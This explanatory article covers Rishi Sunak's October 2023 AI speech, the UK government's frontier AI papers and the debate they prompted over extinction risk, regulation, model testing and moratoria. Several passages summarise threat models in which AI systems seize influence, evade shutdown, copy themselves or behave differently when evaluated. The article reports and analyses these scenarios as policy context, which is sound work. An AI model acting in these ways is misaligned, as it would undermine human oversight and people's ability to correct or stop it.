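# Rishi Sunak's October 2023 AI speech and the UK frontier AI papers: launch and reception

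## Sunak's speech and the three papers

On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, gave a speech on artificial intelligence at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. In it he introduced three government papers on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. The AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting of governments, companies and researchers, began six days later at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London.

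The speech drew attention because a head of government was willing to say that humanity could, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", lose control of AI completely (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023, text released by Downing Street). Sunak also released official risk analysis that drew partly on intelligence assessments, a step he called "highly unusual". The timing added to the interest. The Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, described a turbulent run-up to the summit, in which critics had complained of a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus" on hypothetical risks, and the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, had confirmed her attendance only that day. The institute thought Sunak had responded to the critics by doubling down.

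The government used *frontier AI* to mean highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In October 2023 these were mainly large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The definition excludes powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A model also stops counting as frontier AI once newer models surpass it.

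*Loss of control* means that people become unable to direct or stop AI systems, either because they have handed over decisions or because the systems act to reduce human control. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Loss of control might lead to such a catastrophe, but it could also be far less serious. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks, fraud or weapons development. *Present harms* are those that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, unfair dismissal by algorithm, surveillance and misinformation. The government used the broader heading "societal harms", which also covers future effects such as job losses.

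### Authors, sources and status

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology produced the main paper, the UK Government's *Frontier AI*, a review of published research listed in the press release as "Capabilities and risks from frontier AI". The department expected rapid progress to continue for several years because computing power, data and algorithms were all improving together. It said safety might lag behind because there were no settled standards for testing the models, developers had little understanding of how the models worked inside, and competition might leave companies with too little incentive to spend on precautions. It concluded that the risks needed more research. The "overarching risk" it named was a loss of trust in AI that would deny later generations its benefits.

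Eight outside experts commented on a draft: Alexander Babuta, Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, Sara Hooker, William Isaac, John McDermid, Arvind Narayanan and Irene Solaiman. Their views on AI differed. Christiano has spent much of his career on keeping advanced systems under control, while Narayanan is a prominent sceptic of inflated claims about the technology. The acknowledgements in the main paper state that it does not represent the reviewers' views and that they "only provided comments for consideration". The UK Government's page for *Frontier AI* (2023) says that the paper was written to inform discussion at the summit and "does not represent government policy".

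The UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) was written by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence. It opens with a disclaimer that it is not government policy. GO-Science did the research between April and September 2023, through desk study and consultation with more than 50 experts. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as well as philosophers, lawyers and social scientists. The main finding was that future frontier AI will make today's risks more acute and add new ones that are highly uncertain. GO-Science therefore considered spending on today's problems likely to be good preparation for some of the later ones. It added that a focus on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient".

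To help policymakers plan under that uncertainty, GO-Science wrote five scenarios for 2030:

- *Unpredictable advanced AI*: open-source developers release autonomous agents that catch the world off guard.
- *AI disrupts the workforce*: capable but fairly narrow systems automate jobs and provoke a public backlash.
- *AI "Wild West"*: a great variety of moderately capable systems leaves the authorities struggling with crime and fraud.
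- *Advanced AI on a knife edge*: a large company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at or above human level on most cognitive tasks), and evaluators cannot tell whether it is hiding things from them.
- *AI disappoints*: progress stalls and investors leave.

GO-Science stressed that the scenarios were not predictions. It left out largely benign futures and assumed no new government action so that readers could test policies against difficult conditions.

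The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* has no named author. It is based on research, expert opinion, open material and intelligence assessments. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images or other content, over about 18 months, and excludes military uses.

The sources differ on the day of publication. The GOV.UK page for the main paper gives 25 October. The UK Government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), announced publication "today (Thursday 26 October)", although the footer of its page also gives 25 October. Officials probably posted everything on Wednesday with wording meant for Thursday.

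### Loss of control and extinction in the papers

In the main paper, the department described two ways that humans could lose control of AI. In one, organisations hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper or works as well as people do, and competitors feel they must follow. Users also trust the systems more than they should. As the economy comes to depend on AI, taking back control becomes more expensive and dangerous, and society may drift in a harmful direction even if no developer intended it or built a hostile machine. The department thought the early stages were already visible, and pointed to recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that have misdiagnosed patients in the United States.

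On the other route, AI systems themselves act to gain influence and reduce human control. Such a system would need a disposition to do this and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious person's instructions, or from goals the developers never intended, since many goals are easier to reach with less human interference. The department saw early signs of the ability in manipulation and hacking. It cited an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one opinion, and afterwards agreed with that opinion considerably more often. The department also considered whether systems could survive, copy themselves and adapt on the internet without help. No system of the time could, though researchers had found that AI agents managed some of the relevant tasks.

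The two routes can meet, because a system that already runs important institutions has less to seize.

The department wrote that current capabilities were not sufficient to pose significant risks. Many experts thought the likelihood of losing control very low, and some argued that the subject distracts from present harms, but many others saw a real possibility of a permanent catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would require AI to gain or be given control over systems with large effects, such as military or financial ones, and the department called this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

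In Annex A, GO-Science found that "there is insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), misused or inadequately controlled. It added that many experts consider this "highly unlikely". For it to happen, AI systems would have to outpace the measures meant to contain them, gain control over critical systems and be able to avoid being switched off.

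"Insufficient evidence to rule out" is a weak claim, because it holds for almost any danger that nobody can yet test and gives no estimate of probability. GO-Science was also wary of some of its informants, observing that many of those who expect AGI soon have a commercial interest in it. The experts it consulted expected AGI anywhere between 2025 and 2070, or never.

GO-Science listed three proposed ways an existential threat from AI might arise. A self-improving system might pursue its goal in ways that harm people and resist correction. One company's model might come to underlie many key systems, and then fail. Or people might become irreversibly dependent on systems they do not understand. GO-Science also named abilities that would make the danger more likely, including evading shutdown, cooperating with other AI systems and behaving differently in training than in use. Experts agreed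 to some extent on these warning signs but disagreed about the threat's timing and plausibility, and there were no universally agreed tests for the signs.

### The judgements in Annex B

Annex B, by contrast, is terse and uses the graded language of intelligence assessment, in which each term of likelihood corresponds to a range on a published "probability yardstick". Its central judgement, a comparison with no number attached, is that up to 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, but would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. Digital risks such as cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images ranked highest for both likelihood and impact. The other main judgements have a stated confidence.

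| Judgement, to 2025 | Term used | Range on the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Less skilled actors can attempt attacks that were previously beyond them | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| Threats emerge that nobody has anticipated | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| The need for physical supplies still hampers sophisticated physical attacks by terrorists | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| Criminal use makes fraud, ransomware, voice cloning and similar crimes more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely | 80–90% |
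| Regulation worldwide is failing to anticipate developments | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Physical risks rise as AI enters infrastructure and other physical systems | Likely | 55–75% |
| AI speeds up fields such as quantum computing and biotechnology | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |

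Many experts see extinction as "highly unlikely", according to Annex A, which gives no figure. The last range therefore does not mean that experts gave extinction a 10 to 20% chance.

Annex B does not assess the risk of extinction or of losing control of AI. It comes closest when it notes that experts disagree on whether generative AI is a stepping stone to AGI. Annex B, which draws on material from the intelligence agencies, covers crime, terrorism, disinformation and insecure systems, while the more dramatic possibilities come from the other two papers. The unsigned annex also warns that poor understanding of AI could produce "disproportionate public anxiety" and put some of the benefits out of reach.

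### The speech

Sunak began by saying he had come from Moorfields Eye Hospital, where a model under development was meant to predict heart attacks, strokes and Parkinson's disease from a picture of the eye. He told the audience that it would be easy to give a speech about opportunities like that one, but that a responsible speech had to deal with people's fears.

He then warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. Terrorists could use it to spread fear and destruction on a greater scale, he said, and criminals could use it for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse. Finally, he raised the risk that humans could lose control of AI through what he called "super intelligence".

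The last item is fairly careful compared with the papers, but the lines on weapons and terrorism are less so. In the main paper, the department had reported that experts disagree about how much AI will add to biological risk, and that it was still unclear whether frontier models offered more than existing tools such as web search. Annex B stated that physical supply chains would remain an obstacle for terrorists. Sunak mentioned neither point. He also introduced the whole list as the "stark warning" of reports that included an intelligence assessment, so a listener could easily have concluded that the intelligence agencies were worried about superintelligence, a conclusion that nothing in Annex B supports.

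He then quoted a statement that hundreds of AI experts had signed earlier in 2023, which called for the world to make preventing human extinction by AI a "global priority", as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. He immediately added that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over this now, that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He said he was raising it anyway because the consequences would be incredibly serious and many of the biggest AI developers were themselves warning of it.

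Sunak then set out a three-part plan, beginning with safety at home. Only the developers were testing their models, and he did not think the country should rely on them "marking their own homework". Yet he chose "not to rush to regulate". He argued that Britain should presume in favour of innovation as a matter of principle, and that no one can write sensible laws for something they do not yet fully understand. Instead, the government would build its own expertise. It had already put £100 million into a taskforce, which he claimed was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. Now it would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new kinds of AI for every sort of risk, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. The government announced the opening in a later release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and has since renamed the institute the AI Security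 Institute.

For the second part, Sunak wanted the summit to agree the first international statement on the nature of the risks. He also proposed that the attending countries and organisations nominate a global panel of experts to publish a report on the state of AI science. He modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. The proposal led to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which Bengio chaired.

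Sunak defended the invitation to China, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out one of the leading AI powers. The invitation was his most contentious announcement within his own party. According to The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023), his predecessor Liz Truss was "deeply disturbed" by it and called on him to withdraw it. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the BBC that China had accepted, but Sunak admitted he could not be certain its officials would come.

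In the third part of the speech, Sunak discussed AI's benefits at length. He promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, £2.5 billion for quantum computers and another £100 million for AI research on previously incurable diseases. He said officials had once prepared about 11 document bundles a week for benefits tribunals, and that with AI the same work took less than an hour. He spoke of fusion power, an end to world hunger, dementia treatments and cancer vaccines, and closed by saying he made "no apology for being pro-technology".

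### What the press made of it

News outlets emphasised different parts of the speech. The first short Reuters story, by James and Schomberg, led on the new institute and did not mention extinction. A fuller Reuters report that followed, Sandle's (2023) *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks*, put the role of the state first. The South China Morning Post ran that same report under a headline about regulation, *UK PM Rishi Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI*. City AM's *Rishi Sunak: UK shouldn't 'rush to regulate' AI* also emphasised regulation. Davies's (2023) Euronews article, *UK will tackle 'dangers and fears' of AI*, covered both the dangers and the government's plan not to rush legislation.

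Other outlets led with catastrophic risks. The Independent's headline put human extinction "on same scale as pandemics or nuclear war". This subtly changes the experts' statement, which ranks extinction from AI beside those dangers as a priority but does not compare the size of the risks. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023), a Press Association report, also opened with extinction. HuffPost UK's *Humanity Could 'Lose Control' Of Artificial Intelligence, Warns Rishi Sunak* led on the loss of control instead. It also included a remark, missing from the published speech, that bears on calls for a moratorium. Sunak said nobody should imagine that AI would simply stop, because "it's not going to stop".

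Manila Bulletin's *'New dangers and fears': Sunak outlines AI risks ahead of summit* (2023) differed most from these. It led with Sunak's promise to be honest about the risks and mentioned neither extinction nor the loss of control.

Reports of the speech differed in how much of Sunak's hedging they kept, judging roughly by two phrases: "most unlikely but extreme cases" and the line about not losing sleep. LBC opened dramatically but still gave a fair account, printing both. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* also printed both, and was the only one of these reports to lead on the reassurance, describing AI risks as "serious but nothing to lose sleep over". Sandle, Davies and NBC Philadelphia (2023), which reported the speech for American readers, kept the first phrase and dropped the second. HuffPost cut "most unlikely" from the quotation but put the advice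 about sleep directly under the headline. The Independent replaced the first phrase with an ellipsis and left out the second, though it did report that Sunak did not want to be alarmist. Heale's (2023) sketch for the Spectator, *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested the nickname "Dr Doom" and mentioned extinction and loss of control without either qualification. It also reported that some in Downing Street saw political advantage in a prime minister more fluent in technology than his rivals.

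The press conveyed the papers' caveats less well than the speech's. The Independent, LBC and City AM all reported that the government could not rule out a threat to humanity, but none added that many experts consulted for the same paper thought it highly unlikely. The Independent also wrongly credited GO-Science with the forecasts about crime and terrorism in Annex B, and the Manila Bulletin merged the two annexes into a single study involving 50 experts. City AM listed "societal unrest" and stolen trade secrets among the potential dangers. Both come from the "Wild West" scenario, one of five futures that GO-Science had explicitly said were not predictions. The Independent reported that the government was suggesting a possible "robot tax". The closest passage in Annex A is a question at the end of the scenario on jobs, about whether the tax system should respond to large gains from automation.

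## Support for the warning and the dispute over regulation

Sunak's case for warning about a loss of control rests on how grave the outcome would be and on the developers' own warnings, so it holds even if the danger is unlikely. Sunak thought responding was governments' job because only they can properly assess risks to national security, and only states have "the power and legitimacy" to keep people safe. The companies were competing to build the best models fastest, and did not always understand what those models might become capable of.

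In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Gill (2023) agreed that governments should attend to risks of low probability and high impact, and gave Covid as the example. But governments cannot prepare for every catastrophe anyone can imagine, so they need a reason beyond severity to prioritise the risks from AI. The reason given in the speech was mainly the developers' warnings. These are hard to weigh as evidence, because a company that calls its own product dangerous seems to speak against its interest, but also profits from the belief that the product will be immensely powerful.

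In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz criticised politicians for taking an interest only when powerful men with ties to big tech sounded the alarm, although serious researchers, many of them women, had been doing so for years. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, argued that extrapolation often does no better than chance, so little can come of thinking about long-term risks without data. His argument is an equally good reason to distrust forecasts of catastrophe and confident forecasts of safety. He recommended that independent researchers study failures that had already occurred, such as those of robotaxis in San Francisco.

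### What the supporters endorsed

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* collected more than 20 comments for journalists. It was not a survey, and few contributors simply agreed or disagreed with Sunak. Nicole Wheeler, who studies AI and biological risk at the University of Birmingham, supported the warning most firmly. She wrote that the risks in the main paper "are not over-hyped" and that safeguards must be in place well before anyone is certain that superintelligence is coming. She thought open-source systems made this more urgent, because nobody can put guardrails on a model or track its use once developers have released it. She also wrote that governments were already behind in dealing with the harms of current AI, and she did not want them to repeat the mistake with existential risks.

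Wheeler was much less happy with the rest of the speech. She thought Sunak had promised growth, safety and an attractive place for industry as if these never conflicted. She also thought the claim that only governments can judge national security risks overlooked a government's own conflict of interest when it wants AI companies to bring jobs. By contrast, Michael Osborne, a machine learning professor at Oxford, welcomed democratic control because a few opaque firms otherwise governed the technology.

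Sanjay Modgil of King's College London thought Sunak was right to draw attention to the risks and called his measures commendable, but wanted philosophers and social scientists, as well as technologists, at the centre of the work. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey considered the main paper a good summary. He said that powerful AI had to be aligned with human interests and that "nobody knows how to do that yet". He welcomed the AI Safety Institute, though he would judge it by whether it could access models built abroad, evaluate them quickly and influence their release.

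Stuart Armstrong of the start-up Aligned AI credited the government with a "bold claim" that frontier AI may pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. This overstates the government's paper, which described the risk as hypothetical and hotly disputed. Armstrong's company was working on the problem he described.

People who already worried about extinction were pleased that a prime minister had mentioned it. In *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI* (2023), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader relayed the view of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, that this was the first real recognition of existential risk by a world leader. Another found the statements "moderately strong and reasonable". Readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major concern, were more divided. Some thought the speech favoured faster development with a little safety added,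 while others thought that taking time over regulation might produce better rules.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the summit in *On the UK Summit*, posted on LessWrong a few days after it closed. He judged it a success overall but was disappointed that Sunak's closing speech left out existential risk. When a reporter asked when people should start losing sleep, Sunak answered that experts disagreed, which Mowshowitz did not find reassuring. But Sunak did raise the subject when he arrived at Bletchley that same day, saying there was a case that AI might pose a risk "on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war", according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023). That goes further than the statement about priorities he had quoted at the Royal Society.

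### The case for waiting

Sunak warned of serious dangers but gave two reasons for not legislating, the presumption in favour of innovation and the lack of understanding of AI. He expanded on both in answers to reporters. City AM quoted him as saying that Britain's flexible, principles-based regulation had served technology, life sciences and finance well, and that the government should first build its understanding and then "move to something more practical down the line".

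Gill defended this order because he thought a government should know the facts before jumping to solutions, and that holding back would keep the UK agile in a fast-moving field. But he thought Sunak's optimism about technology had yet to be fully reconciled with his fears, and wondered whether a country that had not settled its own position could lead efforts to agree an international one.

The CBI (2023), Britain's main employers' group, also welcomed the promise not to rush, but its technology director, Benjamin Reid, asked for "immediate effective governance" and wanted the government to pursue its existing white paper on AI regulation as vigorously as the summit. The trade publication ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* went further, arguing that firms wanted clarity and oversight that the hands-off approach would not give them. Wheeler likewise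 thought clear rules would attract companies, since developers found it hard to tell whether their products met vague requirements.

Matthias Holweg, a professor at Oxford's business school, questioned how much Britain could gain by holding back on regulation. He told the University of Oxford that firms prefer to comply with one global standard and were looking to the European Union's AI Act to provide it. If he was right, a company that sold in Europe would bear most of the cost of regulation whatever Britain did.

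Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath agreed with Sunak for a different reason. In his comment to the Science Media Centre, he called the promise not to rush "comforting" and said it would be premature to regulate against an existential threat while researchers disputed whether it was real. He drew on his own research into "emergent abilities", skills that language models seem to acquire without anyone programming them. The main paper cited this research. He and his colleagues attributed these abilities to the models' command of language, their memory and their ability to pick up a task from a few examples. They found no emergent reasoning, and he concluded that people could deploy the models without fear of hidden dangerous abilities.

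Even if this argument is right, it covers only part of the danger, because a model that only follows instructions can still follow a criminal's. Later evidence has also weakened the reassurance about dangerous abilities. *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*, a 2026 statement by the campaign group PauseAI, cites the AI Security Institute's finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network.

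### The case for starting at once

Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, agreed with Tayyar Madabushi that existential risks were not imminent but drew the opposite conclusion. He told the Science Media Centre that negotiations should begin now because a regulatory framework would have to be international and such agreements take a long time. He rejected waiting for full understanding. He suggested interim guidelines that, even if nobody could enforce them, would signal to companies what later rules might require.

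Other critics denied that the government knew as little about AI as Sunak implied. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit* that "we do not need better evidence to justify the regulation of AI". He said more than a decade of research had documented AI's effects and how to manage them. He also argued that if AI was going to transform society, as the government hoped, it needed the kind of governance that other equally important systems have.

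Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that lawmakers can set requirements for a technology without completely understanding it. His example was the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which contained rules on automated data processing long before modern AI. Laws against discrimination work similarly, in that legislators decide which values to protect and companies must uphold them whatever technology they use. Mittelstadt thought that by waiting to see what AI could do, the government would let the private sector determine what was appropriate to regulate.

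This answer is strong on bias, privacy and unfair decisions, where the law can define a wrong and a court can recognise it, but weaker on loss of control. Parliament could require companies to keep their models controllable, but nobody in 2023 had an agreed test for whether they had done so. Even without settled science, a law could impose procedures such as outside evaluation before release, as Wheeler proposed.

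Véliz attacked the presumption in favour of innovation. She said regulation often produces the most impressive innovations, and gave car safety as her example. She recommended *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about the American car industry, as proof that no industry can regulate itself. The history of car safety supports her on both points, but regulators acted only after decades of deaths on the road. That history may be a usable precedent for the harms she most feared, to rights and democracy, but it is a poor one for a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.

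Sunak's own position has the same difficulty. He told reporters, in answers that City AM printed, that the government could choose its response better once it understood the risks, "if they manifest themselves". Waiting is reasonable for fraud, but it cannot work for a permanent loss of control, a danger the speech had just asked people to take seriously before it appeared. Wheeler wrote for the Science Media Centre that harms on the scale under discussion at the summit "can't be addressed after they have occurred".

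LBC reported that, at the end of the summit, Sunak said legislation takes time, while the institute he was building could start quickly and supply the evidence for later rules. He then conceded that "ultimately, binding requirements will likely be necessary", so the dispute became largely about timing. Peter Kyle, Labour's shadow science secretary, had already complained that there were no concrete proposals for regulating the most powerful models.

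### Who was testing the models

Sunak justified the institute by claiming that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety. Two experts in the Science Media Centre collection said this was untrue. Mike Cook of King's College London pointed to public organisations, interest groups and research laboratories around the world that tested AI systems and scrutinised their makers' claims. Wheeler said companies hired outside consultants because developers are badly placed to foresee every risk of a general-purpose model.

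They were right, and Sunak himself said in the same speech that companies had given the UK "privileged access to their models". It would have been accurate to say only that consultants hired by a company depend on it for access and payment, and that outsiders had no general right to examine a frontier model before its release. Companies had no obligation to submit to independent tests, which is a better argument for regulation than for an institute that relies on their cooperation.

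Sunak had said that firms should not mark their own homework. Kieran Zucker, who works on health data at Leeds, immediately objected that Sunak still seemed "content to continue to allow this to happen anyway", with no mechanism to limit any harm that testing revealed. At the summit, governments and companies partly met his objection by agreeing that both should have a role in external safety testing of frontier models, but the agreement was not binding.

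### Voluntary measures and a moratorium

Those who thought extinction a serious possibility considered even compulsory testing too little. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), first released in October 2023, set out the most detailed version of this view. Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, was writing about "responsible scaling policies", voluntary plans under which a company tests its models for dangerous abilities as they grow and adds precautions if it finds them.

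He objected most to where these policies place the burden of proof. Companies in other high-risk industries must show that their plans are safe, but under these policies AI development continues until somebody shows that a model is dangerous. No authority enforces the promises, and a company may set them aside if it thinks a less careful rival is about to overtake it. He also distrusted the tests, because nobody had a complete list of dangerous abilities to look for. If a test found one, there was no proven way to remove it.

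Miotti wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train any model at 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), roughly the scale of ChatGPT. This would have stopped companies from going much beyond what was already on the market. Only a single international laboratory could exceed the cap. Companies that stayed below it but passed a lower threshold would first have to produce positive evidence of safety.

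Sunak and Miotti responded differently to not knowing enough about the models. Sunak would wait to legislate, while Miotti would stop the largest models because he could not call them safe. Miotti's rule is the more cautious if the danger is real and near. If it is not, his rule would lose much more than waiting, since a ban on larger models would also give up their benefits.

On the day of the speech, ITV News asked Sunak whether development should slow down until people understood the risks, and Sky News asked whether he would back a moratorium on AGI, according to the thread *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*. He did not back one. In his answer about slowing down, recorded in the Politics.co.uk live log *Rishi Sunak warns of ‘new dangers and new fears’*, he pointed to the papers' honesty about the risks and assured people that the UK was "ahead of the curve", but he did not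 explain why a slowdown would be wrong.

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, called a pause premature and did not expect "hard controls" from the meeting, according to PauseAI (2023), which protested against the government's plans. The group's director, Joep Meindertsma, replied that forecasters now expected human-level AI in 2026 on average, whereas in 2020 they had expected it in 2055. Such a large shift is a reason for urgency, but it also suggests that these forecasts are unstable.

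Later governments have maintained the refusal. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary in 2026, argued that a pause would leave other nations to exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage. PauseAI answered that it wanted an international agreement covering only the most powerful systems, and had never asked Britain to stop alone. Kendall's objection therefore applies to this proposal only if such an agreement is unattainable or countries could cheat on it. Wheeler thought treaties might be needed to limit AI that nobody can assess or control, but expected them to be difficult to verify.

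The idea has nonetheless gained support in Parliament. In January the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Hansard (2026), the official record. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt urged Britain to lead the effort. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government told them a ban was not the right approach.

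## The criticism that speculative risks came first

Many civil-society groups and academics thought Sunak had his priorities wrong. They made three separate complaints, often without distinguishing them. They said that the government was concentrating on the wrong risks, that it was listening to the wrong people, and that losing control of AI was not a credible danger. A person can accept one of these and reject the others. For example, someone who fears that AI could cause human extinction may still want the government to listen to trade unions. Critics also tended to treat the papers and the summit as one thing, although the summit had a narrower subject.

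### The choice of risks

The best-known protest was the open letter to Sunak of 30 October 2023, which called the summit "a missed opportunity". Its organisers were Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions; and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. According to Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed it, including Amnesty International, Liberty and Mozilla. The longer list in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* includes the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers. It also includes people with a background in AI, such as Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, and Tabitha Goldstaub,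 a former chair of the government's AI Council.

The signatories wrote that for millions of people the harms of AI were "felt in the here and now". An algorithm might fire someone, or a lender might profile an applicant unfairly by postcode. They also wrote that authorities were using biometric surveillance and discredited methods of predicting crime, and that a handful of companies were squeezing out artists and small businesses. They argued that dealing with these problems would lay the foundations for managing future ones. GO-Science had reached a close conclusion in Annex A the week before.

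Speakers at a Royal Society event had made similar points on 25 October, the day before Sunak's speech there. Computer Weekly reported that Ben Brooks, head of policy at Stability AI, said the emphasis on the frontier made old questions about transparency and accountability look new and reduced the debate to "a small basket of speculative risks". He was especially worried about competition, because the digital economy had already ended up with one search engine and two or three social media platforms. Gina Neff, who ran the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, also feared that a few firms would dictate the terms of the economy, and said such questions were not up for discussion at Bletchley. Other panellists raised the employment rights of the people who label training data.

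After the speech, several academics renewed the complaint in comments to the Science Media Centre. Mike Cook thought Sunak's "emotive claims" about terrorism, chemical weapons and extinction distracted people from what AI was already doing. Michael Rovatsos, a professor of AI at Edinburgh, agreed with the warning about criminals and terrorists but said Sunak had overlooked the enormous effects of systems in daily use. He expected the AI Safety Institute to focus on a narrow set of national security threats, probably working closely with the dominant companies. Kerry McInerney, who studies AI ethics at Cambridge, welcomed the greater awareness of risk but did not want bias and misinformation dismissed as "mere 'social harms'".

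Rovatsos was a little unfair, since Sunak had mentioned fraud and disinformation and promised that the institute would look at bias. Unlike the others, Cook made a claim about how frightening warnings affect people's attention, and he offered no evidence for it.

Nicole Wheeler, who supported the warning about extreme risks, objected to Sunak's choice of benefit fraud as a problem for AI to tackle. Between 2013 and 2015, she wrote, an algorithm in Michigan falsely accused more than 30,000 people of such fraud, and one in Australia falsely accused around 400,000 between 2015 and 2019. People on low incomes can rarely afford to challenge a decision that nobody will explain to them. Neither algorithm resembled frontier AI. The best argument against the government's choice of subject is that much of the documented damage came from narrow systems that its definition left out. Kieran Zucker made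 the same point about specialised systems already on sale, which were far more common than general-purpose models and carried most of the same risks.

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that defining safety mainly in terms of extreme risks would leave all existing AI systems outside international governance. That overstates what the government did, because frontier AI included products already in use, such as ChatGPT. But the criticism is fair for the systems in Michigan and Australia, which were left out.

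The most prominent critic was Kamala Harris, who spoke at the US embassy in London on 1 November, the first day of the summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence, but asked whether other harms were not also existential for the people who suffered them. Her examples were a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She suggested that widespread disinformation could be existential for democracy, and concluded that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

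Harris used "existential" both for harms that can ruin one person's life and for threats to humanity. Extinction is irreversible, whereas a court can release someone who was wrongly imprisoned. Her examples support her conclusion about scope, because a government that promises safe AI owes something to the people AI is already hurting, but they do not show that the two kinds of harm are equally large. Both of the threats to humanity she named were forms of misuse, and unlike Sunak, she did not mention a loss of control.

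### What the papers covered

Most of these critics were attacking the summit or the speech. The main paper was more balanced than a reader of their criticism might expect. The department discussed individual risks under three headings, and the approximate length of the text under each, counted by hand, is given below.

| Heading in the main paper | Words | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Societal harms | 1,250 | 31% |
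| Misuse risks | 1,550 | 39% |
| Loss of control | 1,200 | 30% |

The count includes running text and bullet points but not headings, captions or footnote marks. It is based on the web version of the UK Government's paper, which officials updated in April 2025, so the 2023 PDF may differ slightly.

By this measure, speculative risks did not come first. Present harms also appear under the other two headings. The section on misuse describes criminals who already imitate the voices of trusted contacts, and the section on loss of control begins with algorithms that have misdiagnosed patients.

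But length is a crude guide to priorities, and the details are less favourable to the government. More than 500 of the words on societal harms concern false or misleading information and about 450 concern bias, which leaves fewer than 200 for jobs. The department mentioned biased lending and recruitment but not dismissal by algorithm or predictive policing. It mentioned surveillance once, in two paragraphs on market power, which worried Brooks and Neff. It acknowledged that it had chosen only a few societal harms, but said this was "not to downplay the importance of others".

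Annex A is deliberately further from the open letter's concerns. The UK Government's scientists called the importance of reducing today's risks "very substantial" but left the details to other publications, including reports by Parliament, the Alan Turing Institute and the International Monetary Fund. They wrote only a few paragraphs on current harms, mainly about how models amplify the prejudices in their training data.

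Two academics were pleasantly surprised. Brent Mittelstadt told the University of Oxford he was "relieved" to find more about known, near-term risks, because early signs had suggested the summit would be about far-fetched ones. He still called the neglect of AI's environmental impact "a huge oversight". Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, thought the speech and the main paper showed the government moving from existential risks to "more real risks", such as misinformation before the coming British and American elections. He wanted less about language models and more about other harms, such as Facebook's effect on young adults' mental health, which was the subject of lawsuits.

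### The defence of a narrow summit

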